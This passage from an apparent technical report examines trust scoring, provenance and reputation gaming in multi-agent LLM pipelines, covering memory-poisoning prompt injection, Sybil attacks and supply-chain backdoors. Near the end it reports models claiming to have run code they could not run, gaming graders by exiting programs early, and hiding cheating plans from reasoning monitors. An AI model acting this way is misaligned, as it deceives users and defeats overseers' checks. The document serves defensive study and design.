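| I, path integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 if any is private or sensitive, and by 0.15 if any is revoked |
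| F, transformation | 1, minus 0.08 for an agent's message, 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each transformation of a memory, but at least 0.35 |
| P, permission | 1 if the agent may read the item, otherwise 0 |
| V, verification | 1, plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| A, writer reliability | 0.95 by default |

Suppose C's summary comes from a source with a trust of 0.7. The summary and one transformation reduce F to 0.87, and one highly trusted ancestor raises V to 1.05. With a writer reliability of 0.95 and the other factors at 1, the score is

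0.7 × 1 × 0.87 × 1 × 1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.61

MAP-Graph requires 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action and 0.85 for a high-risk action. D could therefore use the summary to answer a question or prepare a draft order, but not to make a payment, assuming the developer has classed payments as high-risk.

The summary only just qualifies for the draft order, and one more transformation would lower its score to 0.59. Without a highly trusted ancestor, a summary like this could never support a high-risk action, since even a perfect source would give it a score of only 0.83.

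The constants also have some odd effects. If the record no longer showed the 0.7 source and nothing else changed, S would rise to 0.80 and the score to 0.69. If the source were private, the score would fall to 0.27, too low even for an answer, although a private quotation may be more accurate than a public page. The score combines whether an item is right with whether D may use it.

For this reason, nobody should read 0.61 as a 61% chance of being correct. If path trust were a probability, the rule for checking would let D use an item unchecked when

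ρ ≥ 1 − c/L

If the possible loss is 10,000 and a check costs 50, that threshold is 0.995. A threshold of 0.85 would suit only actions whose possible loss is less than seven times the cost of a check. Wang, Yan and colleagues describe the ranking as "not a learned calibration of factual correctness".

### From the score to a decision

When an agent proposes an action, MAP-Graph's gate looks at the items that support it and applies four rules in order:

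1. If a high-risk action has any supporting item with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, block it.
2. If no supporting item remains, request another check for a medium-risk action and ask the user about a high-risk one.
3. If a less risky action has a supporting item with such an ancestor, or one that the agent may not read, then block the action, redact the material or request another check, depending on the risk and the cause.
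4. If the highest path trust among the supporting items is below the threshold, redact, request another check or ask the user. Otherwise, allow the action.

Because the fourth rule uses the highest score, one well-sourced item can let a poorly sourced one pass. For example, D's order might have an excellent source for the supplier's address and a weak one for the price. A gate can avoid this by checking the sources of each detail separately.

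Wang, Yan and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 tasks in corporate work, software engineering and research assistance. In each task, four agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took turns, and the last one proposed an action. The correct decision was to allow the action in 960 tasks and to block, redact or recheck in the others.

MAP-Graph allowed an action it should have stopped in 1.52% of tasks. A comparison system that read only each item's own metadata, without tracing its ancestors, did so in 20.81%. MAP-Graph made exactly the right decision in 72.70% of tasks. In 601 of its 737 errors, it chose a different safe response from the correct one, such as redacting instead of blocking. In another 95, it stopped an action it should have allowed. In the remaining 41, it allowed an action it should have stopped, and all of these were in the group of tasks that varied the risk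 of the action.

Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | Unsafe actions | Exact decisions | Unauthorised reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAP-Graph | 1.52% | 72.70% | 0% |
| No path trust | 8.56% | 56.44% | 0% |
| No rules for affected ancestors | 25.41% | 43.15% | 0% |
| No action gate | 27.00% | 42.63% | 0% |
| No permission filter | 0.04% | 78.63% | 100% |
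| Own metadata only | 20.81% | 46.41% | 43.08% |

The gate and its yes-or-no rules about ancestors prevent far more unsafe actions than the graded score does. Removing the permission filter lets agents read everything they try to read without permission, and no gate can undo that. A developer who measured only the final decisions would still prefer the system without the filter, because the agents have more information and the gate still stops most misuse.

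MAP-Graph's advantage over a simpler system that reads an item's own metadata depends heavily on the model. On a sample of 540 tasks, MAP-Graph reduced unsafe actions from 22.59% to 2.04% with Qwen, but only from 2.59% to 1.30% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.30% to 0.19% with GLM-4-9B. With GLM, it also completed slightly fewer tasks successfully than the simpler system. MAP-Graph never overrides an agent that proposes a more cautious response than the gate does, so the gate changes fewer actions when the model is already cautious.

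The tasks are synthetic and come from templates, the actions are simulated, and each result comes from a single run. The researchers chose the constants by hand. Most importantly, the benchmark supplies the labels for trust, privacy, revocation and risk, and MAP-Graph assumes they are correct. The results therefore show how well the software applies correct labels, but not how it handles a forged page labelled as trusted. MAP-Graph would also miss C's change from 4.80 to 8.40, since it deducts the same 0.10 for a summary whether or not the summary changes a price.

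### Ranks instead of scores

A gate can also match risk to evidence without computing a number. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, rank sources in six levels: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) sorts actions into five classes and sets a minimum level for each:

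| Action | Minimum source level |
|---|---|
| Reading | External |
| Navigating | User history |
| Causing an outside effect, such as sending an email | Confirmed by the user |
| Purchasing | Confirmed by the user |
| Changing credentials | Confirmed by the user |

PPMF addresses the problem from the previous section, in which a summary hides an untrusted source. In one example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a workflow called PM-A011. A model stores this as "user workflow memory", and a later agent mistakes it for the user's own habit. PPMF's gate ignores a memory's wording and checks only metadata recorded by the platform. It treats a memory containing the words "user-confirmed" as confirmed only if the platform logged a confirmation.

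For each detail of an action, such as an account or a recipient, PPMF finds the memories that match it and uses the trust level of the least trusted one, so an unrelated confirmed memory can't raise the level of a forged account number. PPMF treats missing metadata as unknown, the lowest level, whereas MAP-Graph gives an item without a recorded source the fairly high value of 0.80.

In one set of synthetic tests with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time without a defence. A content filter reduced this to 20%, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions and made no difference against rephrased attacks. PPMF let through no unauthorised high-risk action and still allowed confirmed ones, assuming correct metadata and labels and fixed risk classes. Under this design, D can't place even a small order without the buyer's confirmation, although Xu and colleagues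 note that a confirmation could cover a period or a range of amounts.

### Whether models choose the right response

Without a gate, the model itself has to weigh the evidence against the cost of an error. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on this in 324 scenarios. A model made three decisions in each, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The scenarios stated the partners' probabilities of success and all the costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point. The expected cost of action a after history h is

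Q(h, a) = E[cost now | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

The sum is over every observation o the model might make next, and V is the lowest expected loss from that point on. This extends the single-check rule to decisions that affect later ones. The regret of a decision is its Q minus the lowest Q available.

GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions optimally in 96.9% of scenarios, while Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5%. Most models tested too often. In 32 scenarios where the best first choice was not to test a partner, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but would lower later losses by only 0.046, and every model except Sol chose it. Some models also skipped useful tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 cases.

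A model can respond to evidence in the right direction and still be too cautious. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after success and an even more protective guaranteed contract after failure.

Models also overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, reserving both advisers' routes initially cost slightly less than following one adviser (1.837 against 1.860). But following one adviser shows the agent whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet and Haiku both chose to reserve both routes. D faces a similar choice, because if it buys on a mixture of prices from two sources, it can't tell afterwards which one was wrong.

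Telling a model the exact probabilities did not reliably help. In a subset of 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors when given them but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. A developer with a good estimate of p may therefore do better to have ordinary software apply the rule than to put the number in D's prompt. Real agents rarely have exact probabilities, so these scenarios leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is estimating them.

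### Respectable sources and repeated claims

The source of a piece of information affects models' answers, but other features of the text can easily outweigh it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or other entity. They measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources changed the probability of an answer. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. All of them favoured a claim with any named source over one without.

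Repetition reversed this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's table once, all the models favoured the social media claim. Repetition moved the preference by 30 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the 34 points from adding a second social media user who agreed. When the two users shared a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text, not to the number of sources.

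This matters for inherited state because copies accumulate along a chain. If A's saved page, B's table and C's summary all contain the forged bank account, D may see it three times although it has only one source. The derivation links show that the copies share a source, and software could use them to give D each claim once, with its original source.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Additional training worked better in one small model, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and most were small or old by current standards, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

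### Agreement among other agents

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested how 12 open-weight models react when seven other participants unanimously give the same wrong answer. With no information about the others, the models gave up their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. Labels changed this considerably:

| Description of the seven participants | Wrong answer adopted |
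|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Same group as the model, average of three kinds of group | 16.7% |
| Different group, average of three kinds of group | 7.6% |
| Different group, with a meaningless colour as its name | 4.2% |
| "Safety-aligned" | 19.6% |
| Not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

Nobody had verified the safety credential, and a colour contains no information about accuracy. Models that resist a group because of its colour would presumably also resist it when it is right, so the lower figures don't show better judgement. Having one participant give the correct answer didn't reliably help either. When that participant belonged to another group and the majority belonged to the model's own, the models adopted the majority's wrong answer even more often, in 21.4% of trials.

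Reasoning step by step before answering halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Soffer and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct consensus, so reasoning may make models less likely to change their answers in general. The researchers recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others, and weighting answers by evidence instead of claimed credentials.

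A track record is better evidence than a group label, but models make poor use of it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models failed to use the history of their dealings with other agents and relied too much on those agents' current opinions. It proposes having the model judge its partners' reliability before combining their answers. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a system that keeps a trust record for each agent outside the conversation and helps the receiver decide whether to accept, reject or question a message. With either method, an author's reputation would be more likely to affect the decision than if it were only a line of history in the prompt.

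### A model's own work and other models' work

If D runs on the same model as C, it might favour C's summary, but the evidence for this is weaker than researchers first thought. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models select 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that writing style would not affect the scores. The models then scored the selections, including their own, from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and the others 3.79, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. No preference for a model's own work remained after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

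Labels had a clearer effect. The same judges scored selections at about 4.9 when they were labeled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when they were labeled as another language model's. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, whether or not it was true. Chae and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which three commercial judges rated blog posts higher under the name Claude and lower under the name Gemini.

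*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a strong preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own output and nine favoured the other model's. A developer therefore can't correct for self-preference with one fixed adjustment. It is safer to keep authors' names in the record, where software can use them to look up reputations, and out of the text D reads when judging the content.

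### How to measure calibration

Trust is calibrated if it matches how often the work turns out to be right. A developer can test this with a reliability curve, which requires scores and outcomes for many items. The developer groups the items by score and plots the share of each group that was right against the group's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If 92% of the items with a path trust near 0.61 turn out to be right, their point lies well above the diagonal.

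Such a curve can also be used to correct a score. For example, D could replace a path trust of 0.61 with the observed 92%, then use 8% as the error probability in the rule for checking.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prices are wrong. System X gives every price a score of 0.95. System Y gives a score of 0.99 to 900 prices, 9 of which are wrong, and 0.59 to the other 100, 41 of which are wrong. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but only Y helps D find the wrong prices.

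The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, captures this difference. It is the average squared distance between the score f and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right item and 0 for a wrong one:

BS = (1/n) Σ (f<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

X has a Brier score of 0.0475 and Y has one of 0.0331, where lower is better. This seemingly small difference matters for D's decisions. If a wrong price costs 400, and checking a price costs 10 and always catches an error, D should check any price with more than a 2.5% chance of error. With X, D has to check all 1,000 prices, which costs 10,000. With Y, D checks 100 prices for 1,000 and loses 3,600 on the nine errors it doesn't check, for a total of 4,600.

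The outcomes have to come from an independent source, such as the supplier's invoice. A later agent's acceptance of a price is a poor substitute, because agents pass on plausible errors. The developer also has to store each item's history and score as they were when D decided, since later revisions would change both.

D's checks are a biased sample because D mostly checks items that look doubtful. To find out how often the others are wrong, the developer has to check random samples of the items D used without checking and the items the gate blocked. This takes many checks when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that a group's error rate is below the 0.5% break-even point from the first example, the developer needs about 600 items in a row without an error. Twelve prices from one summary don't count as twelve independent items, since one bad table could make them all wrong.

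A curve for prices from one version of C's model may not hold for legal clauses or for the next version, so the developer needs separate samples for each type of content and each version. Public benchmarks offer little help because none in the survey by Wang and colleagues covers the complete chain. A company that handles many similar orders can collect the samples from its own invoices, but one that gives its agents a different task every day may never have enough data for a reliable curve.

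## How edit histories are gamed

A reliability curve describes how well a score has matched results so far, but it stops being a good guide once people change their behaviour to raise the score. Suppose agent D no longer has to rely on agent C for price summaries and picks whichever outside agent has the best record. Their owners now earn money from a good record, and some will find it cheaper to improve the record than the summaries. Defences exist against most ways of doing this, but they usually burden honest agents too.

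### One owner with many identities

On an open network, an agent's identity is often just a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. One party can therefore secretly run many identities, known as Sybil identities. If a ranking depends on what agents report about each other, an owner can create a hundred agents to praise another of their agents.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of scores can't prevent this. They treat the reports as a graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another shows how much the first reports trusting the second. A reputation function uses the graph to give every agent a score. Traupman calls the function symmetric if relabeling the agents doesn't change their reputations. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, is symmetric.

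Any symmetric function that ranks one agent above another can be gamed with fake identities. If agent X ranks below agent Y in a graph, X's owner can create a new identity for every agent and copy all the arrows between them. The copy then contains an agent Y′ in exactly Y's position. A symmetric function has to give Y and Y′ the same score, because swapping the original and the copy changes only the names. X's owner now controls an agent that ranks level with Y, although none of the arrows between the original agents have changed.

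An attacker may need far fewer identities than this. Under a stronger version of the theorem in *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), no symmetric function protects a ranking even if each owner can add only one extra identity.

### Trust from a chosen starting point

The theorem doesn't apply if D gives up symmetry and measures trust from a fixed starting point, such as itself. For example, D can treat each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the reported trust, and score each agent by the largest amount that can flow to it from D.

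Suppose D trusts agent A up to 5, and A trusts X up to 2. If nobody else trusts X, X's score is 2. X's owner can create a thousand identities that report unlimited trust in one another, but none of them can score above 2, because any trust they receive from D must pass through A's trust in X. If the software also counts each unit of trust only once, the thousand identities together have no more influence than X had alone.

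This maximum-flow score prevents X from raising its own value, but Loiseau points out that X can still raise its rank. If the flow to Y runs through X, X can withdraw its trust in Y and overtake it. PathRank, an alternative, scores each agent by the best single path from the starting point and prevents both kinds of manipulation. Any agent whose best path runs through X already ranks below X, so X cannot move up by cutting it off.

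*AgentValve* (2026) applies limits of this kind to payments between agents. If a buyer bases payments directly on a global reputation score, the score does not limit how much the buyer can lose. With capacities, the most that D can lose to X and all its Sybil identities depends on how much trust honest agents have extended to them.

However, even an excellent agent scores zero if nobody D trusts, directly or indirectly, has dealt with it. Each receiving agent also has its own set of scores, so a public ranking is impossible. A careless contact can still let attackers gain trust, but only up to the capacity of its own links.

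Asymmetry alone may not be enough either. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri et al., 2021) studies networks in which agents do work for one another, such as file sharing, and proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting the most profitable Sybil attacks.

### Fresh names after bad conduct

Creating a new identity also lets an owner escape a bad record. Loiseau illustrates this with a repeated game between pairs of players. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each round is worth δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1.

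A player who always cooperates earns 1 per round, for a total value of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor on future rounds. A player who cheats earns 2 once, then nothing, because everyone refuses to cooperate with it again. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating if δ is at least ½. But if the cheat can return under a free new name after each round, it earns 2 every round while honest players earn 1.

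An entry fee f can prevent this. Cheating gains 1 now and costs f in the next round, so honesty pays when

δf ≥ 1

With δ = 0.9, the fee has to be at least 1.11, slightly more than an honest player earns in one round, and honest newcomers have to pay it too.

*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) finds that cooperation can survive without a fee if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations. A cheat who changes names then has to start at the bottom again. If newcomers were treated better than players with bad records, everyone with a bad record would take a new name. Friedman and Resnick would prefer an open society that treats newcomers well, but they show that some loss is unavoidable when people can choose whether to keep their reputation.

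WikiTrust starts new authors with a reputation of almost zero, so anyone who abandons a bad record for a new identity has to earn trust again. A market for agents could instead allow each company only one identity and check its legal registration. This keeps bad records attached to their owners, but it excludes anonymous developers and requires a registrar whom every participant trusts.

### Measurements from a public agent registry

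ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries where agents can register and receive ratings. It has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected registry records from three blockchains up to 13 May and found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
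|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged suspected Sybil identities by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer and grouping reviewers with a common source. A common source isn't proof of common control, since customers of one exchange may all receive their first money from the same address. But the behaviour of the largest groups supports the suspicion, because their members moved through long lists of agents, giving similar scores under the same labels.

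Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

Moving a score is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Even if the software limited ratings to 100, the number of top ratings needed to lift an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a threshold τ would be only

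k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with four ratings and an average of 88 needs one more high rating to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that one more was enough for the median agent on all three blockchains. On Base, a rating costs $0.0027, while the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, roughly 259 times as much. The registry doesn't limit ratings to 100, so one extreme value can move an average in either direction, however many honest ratings there are.

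The standard's designers expected others to filter the reviewers and compute better scores, and never meant the raw average to serve as a trust score. But Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems needed to compute those better scores don't yet exist. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this with a second account.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average rating with the median, which an attacker can fully control only by supplying about half of the ratings. They also recommend limiting each reviewer's influence, having found one that rated the same agent 1,181 times. But a median is slower to reflect a decline in quality and offers little protection to an agent with only two or three ratings.

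Xiong and colleagues also want every rating to refer to a payment or a completed task. That would exclude honest users of free services, and an owner could still pay their own agent from another account and recover most of the money. Reviewers could instead put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, but this favours wealthier reviewers. Grouping reviewers by their source of funds would limit Sybil identities but could also group unrelated honest reviewers together. Xiong and colleagues have not tested these changes, and their data don't show whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

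### Trivial edits and staged repairs

An owner can also pad an agent's history with edits that look productive, such as changing commas. Adler and colleagues attach a list of recent editors to each word, which prevents one account from repeatedly raising a sentence's trust with such edits.

Splitting a useful edit into smaller edits to earn more credit is harder to spot because each one is genuine. In the WikiTrust formula from 2007, credit for an edit grows with its size to the power of 0.6. One 100-word edit earns 100<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 16 units, but if the software counts edits separately, ten 10-word edits earn 10 × 10<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 40.

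Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye (2008), in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation*, remove this advantage by making credit proportional to the size of the edit times its quality. Since quality already divides by size, the size cancels out. For an edit that turns version v₀ into v₁, as judged from a later version w, the credit is proportional to

d(v₀, w) − d(v₁, w)

where d is the distance between two versions. If the author then makes a second edit that produces v₂, the total is

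[d(v₀, w) − d(v₁, w)] + [d(v₁, w) − d(v₂, w)] = d(v₀, w) − d(v₂, w)

The middle terms cancel, so the author gets the same credit for two edits as for one that goes straight to v₂. If the author moves the text away from its later form and then back, the credit lost in the first step equals the credit gained in the second.

Another trick needs two accounts. One damages a page and the other repairs it, earning credit when later editors keep the repair. The first account loses its reputation, but the owner can replace it for free. To prevent this, Chatterjee and colleagues limit an author's gain by the reputations behind the two versions used to judge the edit:

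new reputation = max(r, min(r₁, r₂, r + gain))

Here r is the author's reputation, and r₁ and r₂ are the reputations of the people who wrote the earlier and later versions. An author with a reputation of 3 who would otherwise gain 2 points rises only to 4 if r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 8. If the earlier version came from a throwaway account with a reputation of 0, the author stays at 3. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a group of accounts can't raise the highest reputation among them this way without doing work that more reputable editors judge useful.

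If everyone on a new site starts at zero, the rule prevents anyone from ever gaining reputation. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore lift the limit for any edit that goes a fixed time without a negative judgement. This is safe only if a reputable editor looks at every page at least once in that time. Popular Wikipedia articles probably meet this condition, but a spreadsheet that one agent leaves for another may go unread for months.

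Each correction also created a new weakness. Comparing an edit only with the version just before it removes the advantage of splitting an edit into several, but it lets low-reputation accounts deprive good authors of credit by editing just ahead of them. The final method compares each edit with both the preceding version and older ones and uses the lower result. This prevents most of these attacks, but in rare cases it gives up the strict guarantee against splitting.

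On 100,000 articles from the French Wikipedia, the extra protection barely reduced accuracy. Of the edits by low-reputation authors, 31.5% were short-lived, compared with 31.7% under the original method. Under both methods, low-reputation authors made 93.1% of all short-lived edits. These figures come from ordinary editing, so the case that the method resists attacks depends on the proofs.

### Two years of useful work before an attack

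An attacker can earn a good record with legitimate work and abuse it later. This happened to xz Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained enough trust to publish the project's releases, then hid a backdoor in one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
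| 2022 | The maintainer, Lasse Collin, accepts more patches, while other accounts press him to share the work |
| End of 2022 | Jia Tan can change the code directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan prepares a release |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0 with the backdoor |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reveals the backdoor |

The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely on some Linux systems. Freund found it before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the release.

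A score based on surviving edits would have correctly rated Jia Tan highly in January 2024, since the project had kept hundreds of the account's changes. The accounts that pressed Collin probably belonged to the same operation, but no limit on Sybil identities would have removed Jia Tan's contributions from the record, because they were real.

In the game above, an honest player's future is worth 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.95, that is 20, so a player gains from a single betrayal worth 50 even if it permanently destroys their reputation. Reputation can therefore keep a player honest on many small orders, but not on one large enough to make up for losing the rest. D should limit what an agent's record allows it to do, however good that record is.

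For software, one such limit is to require a second person to approve each release. This takes time that a small project may not have. Collin had been maintaining xz largely alone, which is why Jia Tan's help was welcome. The second person could also have been another false identity.

Comparing the release archive with the public repository would have given a more direct warning. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code as test data in the repository, but the script that activated it appeared only in the archive. Release archives routinely contain generated files that are not in the repository, however, so someone would still have had to recognise which difference mattered.

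### Malicious packages with valid attestations

In 2026, attackers used the official release systems of established projects to publish malicious software with valid attestations. On 11 May, they released 84 harmful versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

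The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's release process on GitHub. The code took the temporary credential that identified the process and used it to publish the packages. The attestations correctly named the build service, source repository and release workflow, so a consumer who compared all three with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

An attestation of this kind is a claim about where and how a build took place, not about whether the developers intended everything that ran there or whether the result is safe. D faces the same problem if instructions on a forged web page take over agent C while it works, because the record and C's signature will still be correct.

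Some early reports overstated TanStack's protection. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company that detected the attack, described the attestations as SLSA Build Level 3. According to SLSA, the system behind them met only Level 2. The attackers used a shared file store to carry their code from one run to another. The isolation required at Level 3 would have blocked this.

Isolation also has drawbacks. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own. They lose some flexibility, and their users also have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

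Isolation would not have been enough to stop the attack of 1 June 2026, in which attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to several repositories. According to Unit 42, a security research group, they bypassed code review and published at least 32 packages with valid provenance. The attestations were accurate, because the official system had built the packages from code in the official repositories.

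A consumer could have rejected those packages by also requiring a signed record that someone had reviewed the source code. SLSA's Source Track provides for such records, but few consumers can check every package and all its dependencies. SLSA suggests having a trusted verifier check the evidence and sign a short summary, which saves work but gives the consumer one more party to trust.

Independent rebuilding would have helped with TanStack's packages but probably not with Red Hat's. A second party that built TanStack's packages on separate machines would not have had the attackers' files in its store, so its copies would have been clean. A rebuild of Red Hat's packages from the same malicious source would have reproduced the malware.

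### Reviews and tests that exist only in the record

A recorded review shows that someone pressed a button or wrote an entry, not that they read the work. Two agents with the same owner can keep approving each other's summaries, and an honest reviewer under time pressure may approve work without reading it.

D's software can reject an approval by an agent that never opened the price table, and developers can plant errors to measure how many a reviewer catches. But planted errors take reviewing time, and someone has to make sure none reaches a real order.

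Agents also report work that they haven't done. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code in tests, though it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned its results, it invented explanations, such as having used a laptop outside the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a large sample of typical ChatGPT conversations that 4.8% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. Both models are now more than a year old, and the estimates come from chats, so the rates may differ for current models and for long tasks with tools.

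This is the main argument for having the runtime (the software around the model) write the record. For code, the runtime can record which test command ran, on which version of the files, and with what result, provided the agent's actions pass through it.

Even an accurate record of a passed test can mislead. Researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model in training had learned to make programs stop early in a way that the grading software counted as a success, so an accurate log would show that the tests had passed. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the tests where the agent can't change them and recording a hash of them with the result.

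### Text that tries to sway the reader

Many records allow free text, such as a reason for a change or a description of the agent. If D reads this text, whoever wrote it can influence D, for example by claiming that a senior buyer has already approved the price or by instructing D to skip further checks. Such claims can work even without evidence. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, models adopted a wrong answer more often when its supporters were labelled "safety-aligned".

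The usual defence is to give each field a fixed format and have ordinary software check it before the model sees anything. For example, the approval field could accept only the identifier of a signed approval, which the software then looks up. A written claim that the buyer has approved would fail the check, however persuasive.

ERC-8004 ratings consist of a number and free-form labels, so reviewers can use the same label with different scales. Xiong and colleagues found that half of the ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum were 4 or lower, while others went up to 100, apparently because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100. On Base, some "ratings" were revenues in the thousands. An agent that averaged these numbers would get a meaningless result, even if no reviewer had bad intent. Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that gives each label a unit and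 a permitted range and states whether higher values are better, along with software that rejects values outside the range.

Fixed formats lose information that nobody planned for. If C changed Kestrel's price because the supplier had announced an increase by phone, the list of permitted reasons may have no entry for that. The software can keep the explanation in a separate field marked as untrusted, where a person or a restricted model can read it.

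### When developers select agents by their scores

Scores can distort behaviour even if nobody sets out to cheat. Suppose a developer who wants reliable agents tests 100 versions of an agent and keeps the ten with the highest scores. Five of the 100 tend to leave weak sources out of their records. Under MAP-Graph's formula, leaving out a source with a trust of 0.7 raised the example summary's score from 0.61 to 0.69. If this is enough to put all five in the top ten, their share rises from 5% to 50% in one round.

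Training can have the same effect within one model. In the OpenAI experiments from March 2025, researchers also penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide the plan and often continued to cheat. An agent penalised for every recorded shortcut might likewise learn to take unrecorded ones. No published experiment seems to have trained agents directly on provenance scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

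Developers can treat a missing source as the worst possible source, as PPMF does, so that agents gain nothing by leaving sources out. Honest agents then lose credit for work whose history somebody else lost. Developers can also leave the score out of training and use it only to monitor the finished agent. The score then remains useful as a warning, but developers give up an easy way to teach agents to keep good records.

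Keeping the scoring formula secret makes it harder to game. Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems have little protection beyond secrecy, low stakes or extra information about malicious users. Secrecy has limited value here because an agent can learn from its results which behaviour is rewarded without seeing the formula. Secrecy also prevents honest owners from finding out why their agent scored badly.

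### Testing the work itself

D can avoid many of these problems by checking the work instead of its history. It can open Kestrel's page, recalculate the total or run the code. The result doesn't depend on how many identities praised the author or who signed the summary.

Freund found the xz backdoor this way. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much computing time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to the new version of xz. In the TanStack attack, the release workflow's tests detected a problem and the runs failed, but the malicious code had already published the packages. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published during failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. For D, this means the check has to finish before the payment goes out.

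A test can't reveal behavior it doesn't trigger. The xz backdoor responded to one secret key, so no ordinary login test would have triggered it, and Freund noticed it only because it slowed down logins. A test can also rely on the same source that caused the error, as it would if Kestrel's page were outdated. Where possible, D should check against a source more independent of the work, such as a new quotation from the supplier.

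Testing everything may cost more than the work itself, so D will often have to test a random sample. Suppose a rival supplier offers an agent's owner an amount G to misstate Kestrel's price. D tests a share q of all summaries, a test always reveals the false price, and an agent that D catches loses future business worth V. If the rival pays only when the lie succeeds, cheating doesn't pay when

q > G / (G + V)

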